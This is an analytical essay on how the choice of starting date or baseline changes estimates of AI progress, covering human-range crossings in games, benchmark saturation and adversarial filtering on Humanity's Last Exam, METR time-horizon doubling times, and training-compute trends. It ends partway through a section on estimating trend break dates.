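A model's first internal use is the best starting point for questions about AI speeding up its own development, because a model that nobody uses can't speed up anything. But an unused model can still be stolen. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) separates the two risks by using "internally deployed" only for models that do privileged work, such as AI research, and "unreleased" for the others.

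A capability can also become public on more than one date. Companies have sometimes launched models later in the EU and UK, or not at all, and GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines this across 375 model releases. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed ones. For misuse that a company could block on its own servers, the relevant date may be the open-weight release.

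### How long AI took to cross the human range

Measuring progress from a low human level to a high one, as AI Impacts did for chess, avoids having to decide when a capability first appeared. The table lists the chess estimate alongside those from Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), which covers a strategy video game.

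| Task | First attempt | Beginner level | Top human level | Years from beginner to top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Go | 1968 | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| English draughts | 1951 | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | About 1998 | About 2019 (high professional) | About 21 |

The Go figure is a minimum because early programs didn't play in tournaments and so had no ratings. If the first program, in 1968, already played at beginner level, the crossing took 49 years, as it did in chess.

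The end points also follow different rules. The draughts estimate ends when a program beat the best people, while the chess estimate ends when a program had a higher rating than any person. If the chess estimate ended with Deep Blue's victory in 1997, it would be 40 years, almost the same as for draughts.

The definition of the lowest human level makes an even larger difference. AI Impacts starts from a chess beginner, rated 800, but also cites 1500 as the rating of an average player. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses a list of computer ratings that begins in 1984 with a machine rated 1631, so computers had reached the average player's level by then and took at least 22 more years to pass the best human rating. If ratings rose evenly between 1957 and 1984, computers passed 1500 around 1980, and going from average to best took about 26 years, compared with 49 years from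 beginner to best. This is a rough estimate, because the 1957 rating is doubtful and progress may not have been even.

Comparing tasks is also difficult because "beginner" means something different in each. AI Impacts' three-year estimate for image recognition starts from an untrained adult, who has been recognising objects since infancy, while a chess beginner may have only just learned the rules. Starting the chess estimate from the average player would make the two tasks somewhat more comparable.

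Beginner level is the better starting point for measuring how long machines spend within the range of human ability, while average level is more useful to an employer or regulator who wants to know how soon a machine that matches a typical worker will surpass the best one.

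## Benchmarks whose release date is taken as the beginning

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI models. Because benchmarks have publication dates, many charts of AI progress measure the time from a benchmark's release to the day a model matches human performance on it. On these charts, models tend to match human performance sooner on each new benchmark than on the last.

### From decades to a few years

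Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) published an influential version of the chart in *Dynabench*. They wrote that models once took decades to surpass human performance on a benchmark, but now routinely do so within a few years. One of their examples is GLUE, a set of language tasks published in 2018. Its makers thought the methods of the time could not solve it, but models saturated it within a year.

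The chart puts all benchmarks on one scale by setting the first score at −1 and human performance at 0:

normalised score = (score − human level) / (human level − first score)

Suppose the human level is 90 percent on two tests, and the first model scores 10 percent on one and 80 percent on the other. Both lines begin at −1 (the first model's score) and end at 0 (the human level), although the gap is 80 points on one test and 10 on the other.

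The time to reach human level is the initial gap divided by the speed of improvement. At a steady 5 points a year, a gap of 75 points takes 15 years to close and a gap of 5 points takes one. A fall from 15 years to one could therefore mean that progress became fifteen times as fast, or that the newer test started fifteen times as close to human level. Readers can't tell which explanation is right from the normalised chart, because normalising removes the size of the gap.

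Charts that measure progress from a benchmark's release date are subject to right truncation, because a chart drawn in 2021 can show a 2018 benchmark reaching human level only if that took three years or less.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 language benchmarks without using human level as the end point. Human baselines are often unavailable or inconsistent, and a test can still separate models after they pass human level. They instead asked whether the scores of the top five models were too close together to rank reliably. Their index is

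S = exp(−R²)

where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divided by the standard error of that gap. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues found that 42.9 percent of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those more than five years old. The gap would be much wider if makers always set their tests equally far ahead of current models, because few new benchmarks would be saturated and nearly all old ones would be. The researchers found age to be one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when they analysed many properties together, but the trend with age alone was not statistically significant. They selected benchmarks with up-to-date results, so the sample probably lacks old tests that researchers abandoned after models mastered them.

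The point at which a benchmark counts as saturated is also a choice. Suppose the best model scores 70 percent on a 2,500-question test and the fifth-best scores 60. By the usual formula, the gap is more than seven standard errors. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, so that very large tests don't dominate. The gap is then about one standard error, and their saturation index is 0.33, which they class as moderate.

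### Why release dates are not comparable

Some tests, such as chess, are much older than the programs that attempt them, so the first programs had a lot of room to improve. Researchers usually publish a modern benchmark, however, because models have done well on an older one. *Dynatask* (2022) describes this cycle in language research, and Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam* traces a recent example. As scores approached or passed 85 to 90 percent, attention moved from MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, to a harder version, then to the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, and then to Humanity's Last Exam.

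A benchmark's release date depends partly on how good models already are. Suppose models will reach 90 percent on some set of questions in November 2026. Measured from release, reaching that score takes ten years if the benchmark's makers publish it in November 2016 and 22 months if they publish it in January 2025, assuming that developers don't train their models for the test.

Makers want their tests to last, so when models master one unexpectedly early, progress has been faster than its makers expected. This happened with GLUE, which its makers expected to be much harder, but it doesn't show that progress was faster than in earlier decades. Phan, Gatti and colleagues were less surprised by progress on their own test. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), they wrote that models could plausibly exceed 50 percent by the end of that year.

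Models can also seem to have nearly mastered a skill or barely begun to learn it, depending on which benchmark is taken as the starting point. SNLI (2015) and MNLI (2018) test whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. By 2021, the best models scored over 90 percent on both, but no more than 50 percent on the later rounds of ANLI, a 2020 test of the same skill.

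### How adversarial filtering lowers the first scores

ANLI's low scores come from how its makers collected it. A writer saw a passage and a required answer, such as "contradiction", and wrote a statement meant to make a particular model answer wrongly. Other people checked the examples that fooled the model. In the later rounds, writers succeeded in fewer than one in ten attempts, so the test consists of cases that were unusually difficult for those models. Kiela and colleagues recognised the risk of fitting a test too closely to one model, and used two models with different designs in their next round.

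Other makers write the questions first, run current models on them and remove the ones that models answer correctly. Both methods are forms of adversarial filtering, and both lower the first scores, partly because the remaining questions are harder for every model. But some questions also remain only because the tested models were unlucky, or happened not to know something that an equally good model knows. A new model can answer some of these correctly and so score higher without being better.

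A hypothetical example illustrates the size of both effects. Suppose a benchmark's makers collect 10,000 questions, of which 5,000 are easy, 3,000 medium and 2,000 hard. Current models have a 90 percent chance of correctly answering an easy question, 50 percent for a medium one and 5 percent for a hard one. The makers test four models and keep only the questions that all four get wrong. If the models' results are independent among questions of the same difficulty, about 1,817 questions remain, of which 1,629 are hard and nearly all the rest are medium.

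An equally good model that the benchmark's makers did not use to filter the questions scores 9.7 percent on them. A model they did use scores lower, because models often repeat their mistakes. If it repeats its wrong answer half the time and otherwise tries afresh, it scores 4.8 percent.

The table also includes the next generation, with chances of 95, 70 and 15 percent on the three kinds of question, and a much later generation, with chances of 99, 95 and 75 percent.

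| Model | Score on all 10,000 questions | Score on the filtered test |
|---|---|---|
| Current model used in the filter | 61% | 4.8% |
| Equally good model not used in the filter | 61% | 9.7% |
| Next generation | 71.5% | 20.7% |
| Much later generation | 93% | 77.1% |

The next generation of models appears to gain about 16 points on the filtered test, but about 5 of those points, or 30 percent, come from comparing a model used in the filtering with one that was not. A much later generation gains 72 points, of which the same 5 are only 7 percent. Selection therefore matters most just after release, when people are most likely to be looking for the first signs of progress.

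Ratios exaggerate the early gain even more. The next generation scores 4.3 times as high as the first on the filtered test, but only 1.2 times as high on the full set of questions.

A milder filter avoids most of the bad luck. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, uses a hard subset of the physics benchmark CritPt v2. It leaves out 30 of the 70 problems because seven leading models solved them in all five attempts, which is unlikely to be chance. The filter still changes the scale. A model that solves those 30 problems and 40 percent of the others scores 66 percent on the full set but 40 percent on the subset. As long as later models keep solving the 30, every gain looks 1.75 times as large on the subset.

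### Humanity's Last Exam

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) because models were scoring over 90 percent on older tests. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, competing for $500,000 in prizes.

Each question first had to be too hard for current models. The filter used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two other versions of o1 for questions without images. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. Phan and colleagues recorded more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed and went on to human review.

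Reviewers with graduate degrees then chose the best questions, and the makers published a set that they later cut to 2,500. According to the benchmark's results page, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the makers also looked during this final revision for questions that a model answered correctly only with web search, and removed those that a person could easily find online. This filter would have lowered the scores of early models that used search tools.

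In the January 2025 paper on Humanity's Last Exam, the best score on the full set was 8.0 percent, by o1. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the model scored 74.2 percent with tools. The duration of this rise depends on which event counts as the beginning. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, the makers called for questions in September 2024, 26 months before the later score. The duration is 22 months from the paper, 19 from the final set of questions in April 2025, and 10 from January 2026, when Nature published the paper as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

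### How much of the rise selection could explain

The models used to filter questions scored between 2.7 and 8.0 percent on the finished test, although they had already answered nearly every question incorrectly. These scores reflect variation between attempts. Phan and colleagues warn that low scores partly result from the test's design, and that small increases near zero are weak evidence of progress.

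Models from the same period that were not used in the filter give a rough estimate of the selection effect. Grok 2 scored 3.0 percent and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 6.6 percent, both within the range of the filter models. On the questions without images, DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5 percent and o3-mini 13.4 percent. If the whole difference between o1 and o3-mini came from selection, it would account for 5.4 of the 66.2 points gained by November 2026, or about 8 percent of the gain.

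That estimate could be too high, since o3-mini was a newer model and was tested on only part of the benchmark. It could also be too low, because models trained on similar data make similar mistakes. Filtering against o1 may therefore have lowered o3-mini's score too, and a model with very different training might have gained more.

The spread of later scores is stronger evidence. Filtering the questions gives models that weren't used in the filter a one-time advantage over those that were, but it can't easily explain large differences among the models that weren't used. The Scale Labs page lists 55 results on the same questions, ranging from 2.7 to 54.8 percent, each with a margin of error of about two points or less. Twenty are above 20 percent, and they are spread across the range instead of clustering at one new level.

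Part of the rise comes from tools, which the January 2025 models did not have. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 56.8 percent without tools and 64.7 percent with them. This difference in elicitation is larger than the rough estimate for selection. The rise is still large without tools. In independent tests by Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5 scored 55.5 percent on the 2,158 text-only questions.

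Models may also have scored well by matching flawed answers. Phan and colleagues reported that experts disagreed with 15.4 percent of the answers. The makers have since produced HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions that they cleaned and refined with help from researchers. *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 percent on it. Artificial Analysis also runs this test without tools, so neither flawed questions nor web searches can account for most of that score.

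HLE-Diamond can't remove the original selection, because its questions are a refined version of the same filtered set. It also can't rule out memorisation, because the HLE questions have been public since early 2025 and newer models may have been trained on some of the answers. The makers keep a private set of questions to check for this, but Scale Labs does not report scores on it.

All these corrections are compatible with the view that AI is progressing quickly. A model that answers about one question in twelve correctly is very different from one that answers three in four, even if the starting score is off by five or even ten points. Scores rose by 3.0 points a month measured from o1's 8.0 percent, and by 2.8 points a month measured from o3-mini's 13.4 percent.

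This reply is convincing for the total rise on HLE. It doesn't show that progress was faster than on earlier benchmarks, because HLE's makers set its difficulty to suit the models of late 2024. Multiples are also unreliable here. The November 2026 score is 27 times GPT-4o's, 9 times o1's and 5.5 times o3-mini's, even though those three models scored within 11 points of each other.

### Scoring old models on new tests

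The most direct remedy is to run older models on a new test, so that its results extend back before its release date. If models from 2020 to 2024 had improved steadily on the same questions, a rise after release would look like part of a longer trend. Running o1 on HLE-Diamond would show how much scores have risen on the cleaned questions.

This works poorly if the older models all score near zero, which is likely when a test excludes every question they could answer. Benchmark makers could also keep a random sample of the rejected questions, check them for quality and report scores on that sample. In the calculation above, the two current models correctly tie at 61 percent on the full set of questions, but one looks twice as good as the other on the filtered test.

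Scoring older models on a new benchmark requires running them before companies withdraw them. For a fair comparison, the older models need the same tools as newer ones. Even then, only the newer models could have seen the benchmark's questions in training, which may raise their scores.

Revising a benchmark or an index can also distort estimates of progress. In September 2026, HLE's makers released HLE-Rolling, a version that replaced some easy questions with harder ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its overall index the same month because models had saturated it. After either kind of change, an analyst should run the same models on both the old and new versions. Otherwise, lower scores on a harder test can look like a slowdown, and the later rise in scores can look like faster progress.

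When no single test covers the whole period, analysts can place many benchmarks on one scale, as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index does. A simple version gives each model an ability, θ, and each benchmark a difficulty, D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − D))

A model scores 50 percent when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If a model scores 90 percent on an old benchmark and 50 percent on a new one, the new benchmark is about 2.2 units (ln 9) harder. A later model that scores 90 percent on the new benchmark is therefore about 2.2 units more capable than the first model. This calculation requires scores from models tested on both benchmarks, but not the release date of either.

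Filtering can still distort this scale. In the worked example, the filter model scores 4.8 percent and so looks 0.75 units less able than an equally good model that scores 9.7 percent. This difference accounts for nearly half of the apparent gain to the next generation, compared with 30 percent when measured in percentage points, because the scale stretches differences near zero. For HLE, the difference between o1 and o3-mini makes up about 16 percent of the rise on this scale, twice its share in percentage points. Analysts can reduce the error by estimating a benchmark's difficulty without the models used in the filter.

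## How the first data point changes an AI growth trend

The first observation in a fitted trend hardly matters when growth is steady. But if growth sped up or slowed down, the starting point determines how much the earlier pace affects the estimate. Analysts have estimated that METR's time horizons, probably the best-known measure of AI progress, double every seven, six, four or three months. These estimates differ mainly because the analysts started their trends in different years.

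### Why the earliest points count for so much

Analysts usually estimate a doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of a capability measure. With base-2 logarithms, an increase of 1 means one doubling, so the slope b is the number of doublings per year and the doubling time is 12/b months. The earlier least-squares formula simplifies to

b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)yᵢ / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where tᵢ is now a model's release date and yᵢ the logarithm of its capability. Doubling one model's measured capability adds 1 to its yᵢ, which changes the slope by (tᵢ − t̄)/Σ(tᵢ − t̄)². A model released on the average date has no effect on the slope, and the models released furthest from that date have the most.

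AI data often include a few old models and many recent ones, so the average date is close to the present. Suppose a series has one model from the start of each of 2019, 2020 and 2022, then one every three months from the start of 2023 to the spring of 2025. The oldest model came out 4.25 years before the average date and the newest 2 years after it, so an error in measuring the oldest changes the slope more than twice as much as the same error in measuring the newest. If the true doubling time is 7 months, measuring the oldest model at half its true level lowers the estimate to 6.6 months, while measuring the newest at twice its true level lowers it to 6.8.

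### When the doubling time itself changes

Suppose capability doubles every 7 months for 60 months and then every 4 months for 24 months, with no measurement error. An analyst who starts at the beginning counts 14.6 doublings in 84 months, an average of one every 5.8 months. An analyst who starts two years before the change gets an average of 5.1 months, and one who starts at the change gets 4.0 months.

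The table shows how long five more doublings, a 32-fold increase, would take at each average rate. It also shows the results of fitting a line to monthly data.

| First observation | Average doubling time (months) | Five further doublings (months) | Least-squares doubling time (months) | Months until the fitted line reaches that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the series | 5.8 | 29 | 6.1 | 38 |
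| Two years before the change | 5.1 | 25 | 5.1 | 29 |
| At the change | 4.0 | 20 | 4.0 | 20 |

Over the whole series, least squares gives a slower rate than the simple average, because growth in the final months raises only the last few points. The fitted line therefore responds slowly to a change in the growth rate. One year after the change, it would still have given a doubling time of 6.6 months.

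The line fitted to the whole series also ends 1.3 doublings below the latest measurement. Reading the forecast date off this line gives a wait of 38 months, while applying the line's doubling time to the latest measurement gives 30. The two forecasts differ by eight months even though they use the same data, window and slope.

All three averages describe the past correctly, but only the 4-month figure describes the current pace. It gives the best forecast only if that pace continues.

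### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure using about 170 tasks from three collections. The 97 HCAST tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people between a minute and about 30 hours. The handful of RE-Bench tasks are machine learning research problems, each assigned a length of eight hours. METR also wrote 66 tasks, called software atomic actions (SWAA), that take between 1 and 30 seconds. One of them is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password.

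For the HCAST tasks, METR timed skilled professionals, who earned bonuses for succeeding and for working quickly. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. This mean averages by ratio, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the length instead. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a web application that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer.

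Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and METR fitted a logistic curve to the results. Rearranged, its formula is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 percent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the paper, h was 59 minutes and the model succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, so β was close to 1. With that β, the model would complete a four-hour task about 20 percent of the time. The last step was to fit a straight line to the logarithm of h against each model's release date.

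### How the oldest models got their scores

Models released before 2023 failed every task longer than a minute. GPT-2, from 2019, couldn't attempt the longer tasks because it could read too little text at once to work with METR's software. Kwa and colleagues gave it zero on all of them because GPT-3, a far more capable model, had scored zero. Leaving out these assumed zeros made a negligible difference. The horizons of the oldest models, which have the most influence on the slope, therefore come almost entirely from the 66 short tasks.

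Some early points also come from substitute models. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested the closest available models and plotted their scores at the originals' release dates.

A more serious concern is that METR timed short and long tasks differently. The times for the short SWAA tasks exclude the time needed to become familiar with a problem, while the times for the longer HCAST tasks include much of it. In METR's test on problems from its own code, contractors unfamiliar with the code took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

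If the long tasks' times are too high relative to the short tasks' times, the trend since 2019 is too steep. At METR's estimated doubling time of 7 months, six years contain about 10.3 doublings. If the long tasks' times were four times too high, two of those doublings would come from that error, and the corrected doubling time would be about 8.6 months. The error would not change the slope of a trend fitted only to models measured on the long tasks, because it would multiply all their horizons by the same factor.

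### Three doubling times from the same paper

Kwa and colleagues reported in March 2025 that time horizons had doubled every 212 days (about seven months) since 2019, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 percent made the horizons much shorter but gave almost the same doubling time, 213 days.

Kwa and colleagues had not originally planned to go back to 2019. Their exploratory work covered nine models from 2023 and 2024, without the short tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet added, the doubling time was 191 days. But only two of these models came from 2023, and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of about three months. The researchers decided that forecasts from so little data wouldn't be robust, so they wrote the SWAA tasks to extend the trend into the past.

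The estimates of 212 and 191 days differ by 11 percent, and Kwa and colleagues treat this agreement as support for the long trend. This is useful evidence because the shorter series doesn't depend on the SWAA tasks. However, the estimates are not independent, since both include the models from 2023 onwards. The agreement also doesn't explain the much faster rate among the 2024 models.

The three windows give forecasts that differ by up to about two years. Going from 59 minutes to 167 hours, about a month of human work, takes 7.4 doublings. Counting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February 2025, a model would reach 167 hours in mid-2029 at 212 days per doubling, in early 2029 at 191 days, and in spring 2027 at 104 days, the paper's more exact figure for the 2024 models. Kwa and colleagues' own extrapolation ranged from late 2028 to early 2031.

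The same paper gives an example of errors in early data points making a trend too steep. On SWE-bench Verified, horizons seemed to double about every 70 days from late 2023 through 2024. But this benchmark uses annotators' guesses about how long each task takes, and these were too low, especially for the easiest tasks. This probably made the earlier, weaker models' horizons too short, exaggerating later progress.

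A later version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, lists o3 as an example of a frontier model, with a horizon of around 110 minutes. That is almost double Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, though OpenAI released o3 only about two months later. The paper's estimate of the doubling time since 2019 remained approximately seven months. A single new model can't move a six-year trend much, which makes the estimate less sensitive to noise but slower to reflect a real change.

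### Faster estimates in 2025 and 2026

Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Kwa and colleagues' estimate for 2024 models was much shorter, at 104 days. Few leading models come out in a single year, so the estimate can depend heavily on which one comes first.

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of its measurements that added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a commentary on the release, reports that METR now gave separate estimates by starting year, with horizons doubling about every four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and every three months for models from 2025 alone. The commentary uses 3.5 months as a compromise, at which horizons would grow about elevenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold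 at the original rate.

Even the longer tasks soon became too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the expanded set as nearly saturated, and since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has stated that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published another update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer, and also more open-ended ones.

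Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the length of tasks AI can finish was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

| Estimate | Models included | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days (7.0 months) |
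| Kwa and colleagues, without the short tasks | 2023 to early 2025 | 191 days (6.3 months) |
| Kwa and colleagues | 2024 only | 104 days (3.4 months) |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 to August | About 135 days (4.4 months) |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | 2024 and 2025 | About 4 months |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | 2025 only | About 3 months |

Newsroom America and Faisal write that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months. The original headline figure was seven months, and four was only a tentative estimate for 2024 in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The pace appears to have almost doubled if 3.6 months is compared with seven, but barely changed if it is compared with four.

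In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls a January 2026 forecast of the longest horizon AI would reach by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised the central forecast to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of around 40, because the recent pace might have been faster. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

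The result in November provides a check on the competing rates. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. After a year of growth, that becomes 16 hours with a seven-month doubling time, 39 hours with four months and 77 hours with three. If a work week is 40 hours, the four-month rate came closest. The check is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but the seven-month projection is too low by more than a factor of two.

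### How modelling choices affect the trend

Changing the starting year is only one way to get a different trend. In a March 2026 note, METR estimated how much the horizons themselves depend on its tasks and statistical methods.

The note describes a mistake that METR had just corrected. A penalty in METR's fitting procedure made the success curves too shallow. This tended to make weak models' horizons too short and strong models' horizons too long, and both errors exaggerate growth. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and changed earlier models' horizons less.

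| Choice | Effect on recent models' 50 percent horizons |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the set | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35 percent lower |
| Private tasks only | 40 percent lower for Opus 4.6, mostly within 5 to 10 percent for others |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30 percent lower, with 0 to 60 percent possible |

Because of the shape of the fitted curve, strictly better results can lower a model's estimated horizon. When METR edited Opus 4.6's results so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve dropped more steeply without the surprising failures on easy tasks. Using only private tasks changed the estimate mainly because of RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 did unusually well on a few public problems. METR asked Anthropic whether the model had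 trained on them, and Anthropic said no.

Most of these choices lower the newest horizons more than the old ones, so they slow the trend, especially over a short window. A 40 percent cut to a horizon removes about three-quarters of a doubling. If only the newest model's horizon falls by this amount, the end-to-end doubling time of a seven-year series with 13 doublings rises from 6.5 months to 6.9. For a one-year series with 3.5 doublings, it rises from 3.4 months to 4.3.

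Random errors also affect the slope more in short windows. If companies release models at an even rate, the standard error of the slope is proportional to 1/T^1.5, where T is the length of the window. Cutting the window from six years to one makes the standard error about 15 times as large. The increase is smaller for METR's data, because companies have released more models in recent years.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, because such errors mostly move the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

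ErnestScribbler describes one bias that could change the slope of the trend. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest. METR's estimates of recent models' horizons would then be too short, and true growth would be faster than METR estimates. METR would have to release more data for anyone to test this.

The evidence so far suggests that the starting year matters more than the timing of tasks. Moving the starting year from 2019 to 2025 cuts the doubling time by more than half, while no variation in the reanalysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

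### Doublings that are not equally hard

Part of the apparent acceleration could come from the unit of measurement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* recalculates the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

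This is another reason the first model in a window matters. Kwa and colleagues put GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus in the range from 5 to 30 minutes, so a trend that starts with one of them includes some easy doublings that a trend starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 59 minutes, leaves out. The flat stretch could explain some of the speed measured in 2024, but it can't explain why the estimate for 2025 alone is at least as fast.

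### Curves that agree about the past

The fitted curve doesn't have to be an exponential, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. METR reports that an exponential fits the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve (the latter would reach infinity at a finite date). It also rejects an S-curve, because it has seen no sign of slowing and small changes in early data would enormously change the level at which the curve flattens. Ge and colleagues nevertheless fitted an S-curve, as described earlier.

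Much milder differences in shape are very hard to detect. Take a steady seven-month doubling time over six years. Now add one curve that speeds up gradually and one that slows down gradually, both with the same first and last values as the steady curve. Let them differ from it by at most half a doubling, a factor of 1.4, which they do in the middle of the period. In the notation used above, with t in years, the three curves are

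y = 1.71t, y = 1.71t + 0.056t(t − 6) and y = 1.71t − 0.056t(t − 6)

METR's estimate for a single model is often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, so it would be hard to tell these curves apart with data from a dozen or so models. Yet four years after the data end, the accelerating curve is 4.7 times as high as the steady one and 22 times as high as the slowing one.

Starting the trend later keeps older data from skewing the estimate of the current slope, but the shorter window makes it harder to see whether the slope is changing. Deciding whether the pace really changed in 2024 requires a statistical test for a break in the trend.

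### Whether to use the long window or the recent one

METR went back to 2019 because a handful of recent models gave unstable estimates. This was a good reason in March 2025, when the estimate for 2024 rested on about six models. Anyone who searches a noisy series for a steep stretch will find one, even if the underlying trend hasn't changed.

*METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that newer data have confirmed the faster pace. It also cites Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which likewise began rising about twice as fast in early 2024, so the faster trend is unlikely to come only from METR's choice of tasks. Results from the older models also reveal little about today's methods, because companies have since scaled up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes.

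That explanation is also a reason to expect a slowdown. Reinforcement learning began with a small share of training computation, so companies could multiply it quickly without spending much more in total. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. The commentary therefore predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 and return to the seven-month rate. Even then, two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave horizons about ten times as long as two years of doubling every seven months. One reader added that the 80 percent horizons seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, then surge, then return to the earlier slope. If so, the long window is better because it averages over both the stagnation and the surge.

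The 3.6-month figure from November 2026 suggests that the slowdown had not begun by then, although a trend fitted to several years of data would show a slowdown only after a delay. The recent window is now the better choice for describing the current pace, and the seven-month rate is out of date. Forecasts of AI takeoff that extend the trend for years also need an argument that the cause of the faster pace will last.

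Even a well-measured recent trend covers only some kinds of work. A computer can check the answers to most of METR's tasks, and Newsroom America reports that models do worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff rated the results "clearly below the bar" a year ago, but rated those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". These ratings show improvement, but two verbal ratings aren't enough to calculate a doubling time.

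### The growth of training compute

Training compute, the computing power used to train AI models, is an older example of a fast trend from a short window. Kwa and colleagues cite an analysis in which Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI found that training compute had doubled about every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grown about 11.5-fold a year.

Later estimates are much lower. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, Whitfill and colleagues found that compute had historically grown three- to fourfold a year, or doubled every 6 to 7.6 months. Someone who extended OpenAI's trend from 2018 to 2023 would have expected compute to grow about 200,000-fold, while the later estimate implies 240- to 1,000-fold growth.

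OpenAI's window left out the slower growth before 2012. Kwa and colleagues also cite research by Sevilla and others, which found that compute began growing faster around 2010, when the deep learning era began. A series that goes back well before 2010 therefore mixes two different growth rates, which is a good reason to leave the earlier period out. The forecast would have failed because the pace within the new era didn't last, and nobody could have learned that in 2018 by choosing a different first year.

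Unlike time horizons, compute has an obvious limit, which is its cost. When compute grows faster than chips get cheaper, spending must rise. *METR time horizons now 10x year* expects rising spending to slow the growth of compute after 2030, when continuing at the same rate would cost trillions of dollars. If longer time horizons depend on more compute, their growth would slow too, whichever year the fitted trend starts.

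## Finding the date at which progress sped up

To decide whether AI progress changed pace in 2024, an analyst has to judge whether there was a break at all and estimate the break date. Economists have long studied both problems, partly because they have argued for decades about when modern economic growth began.

### Trying every date

The formula for a line that bends once is

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ)

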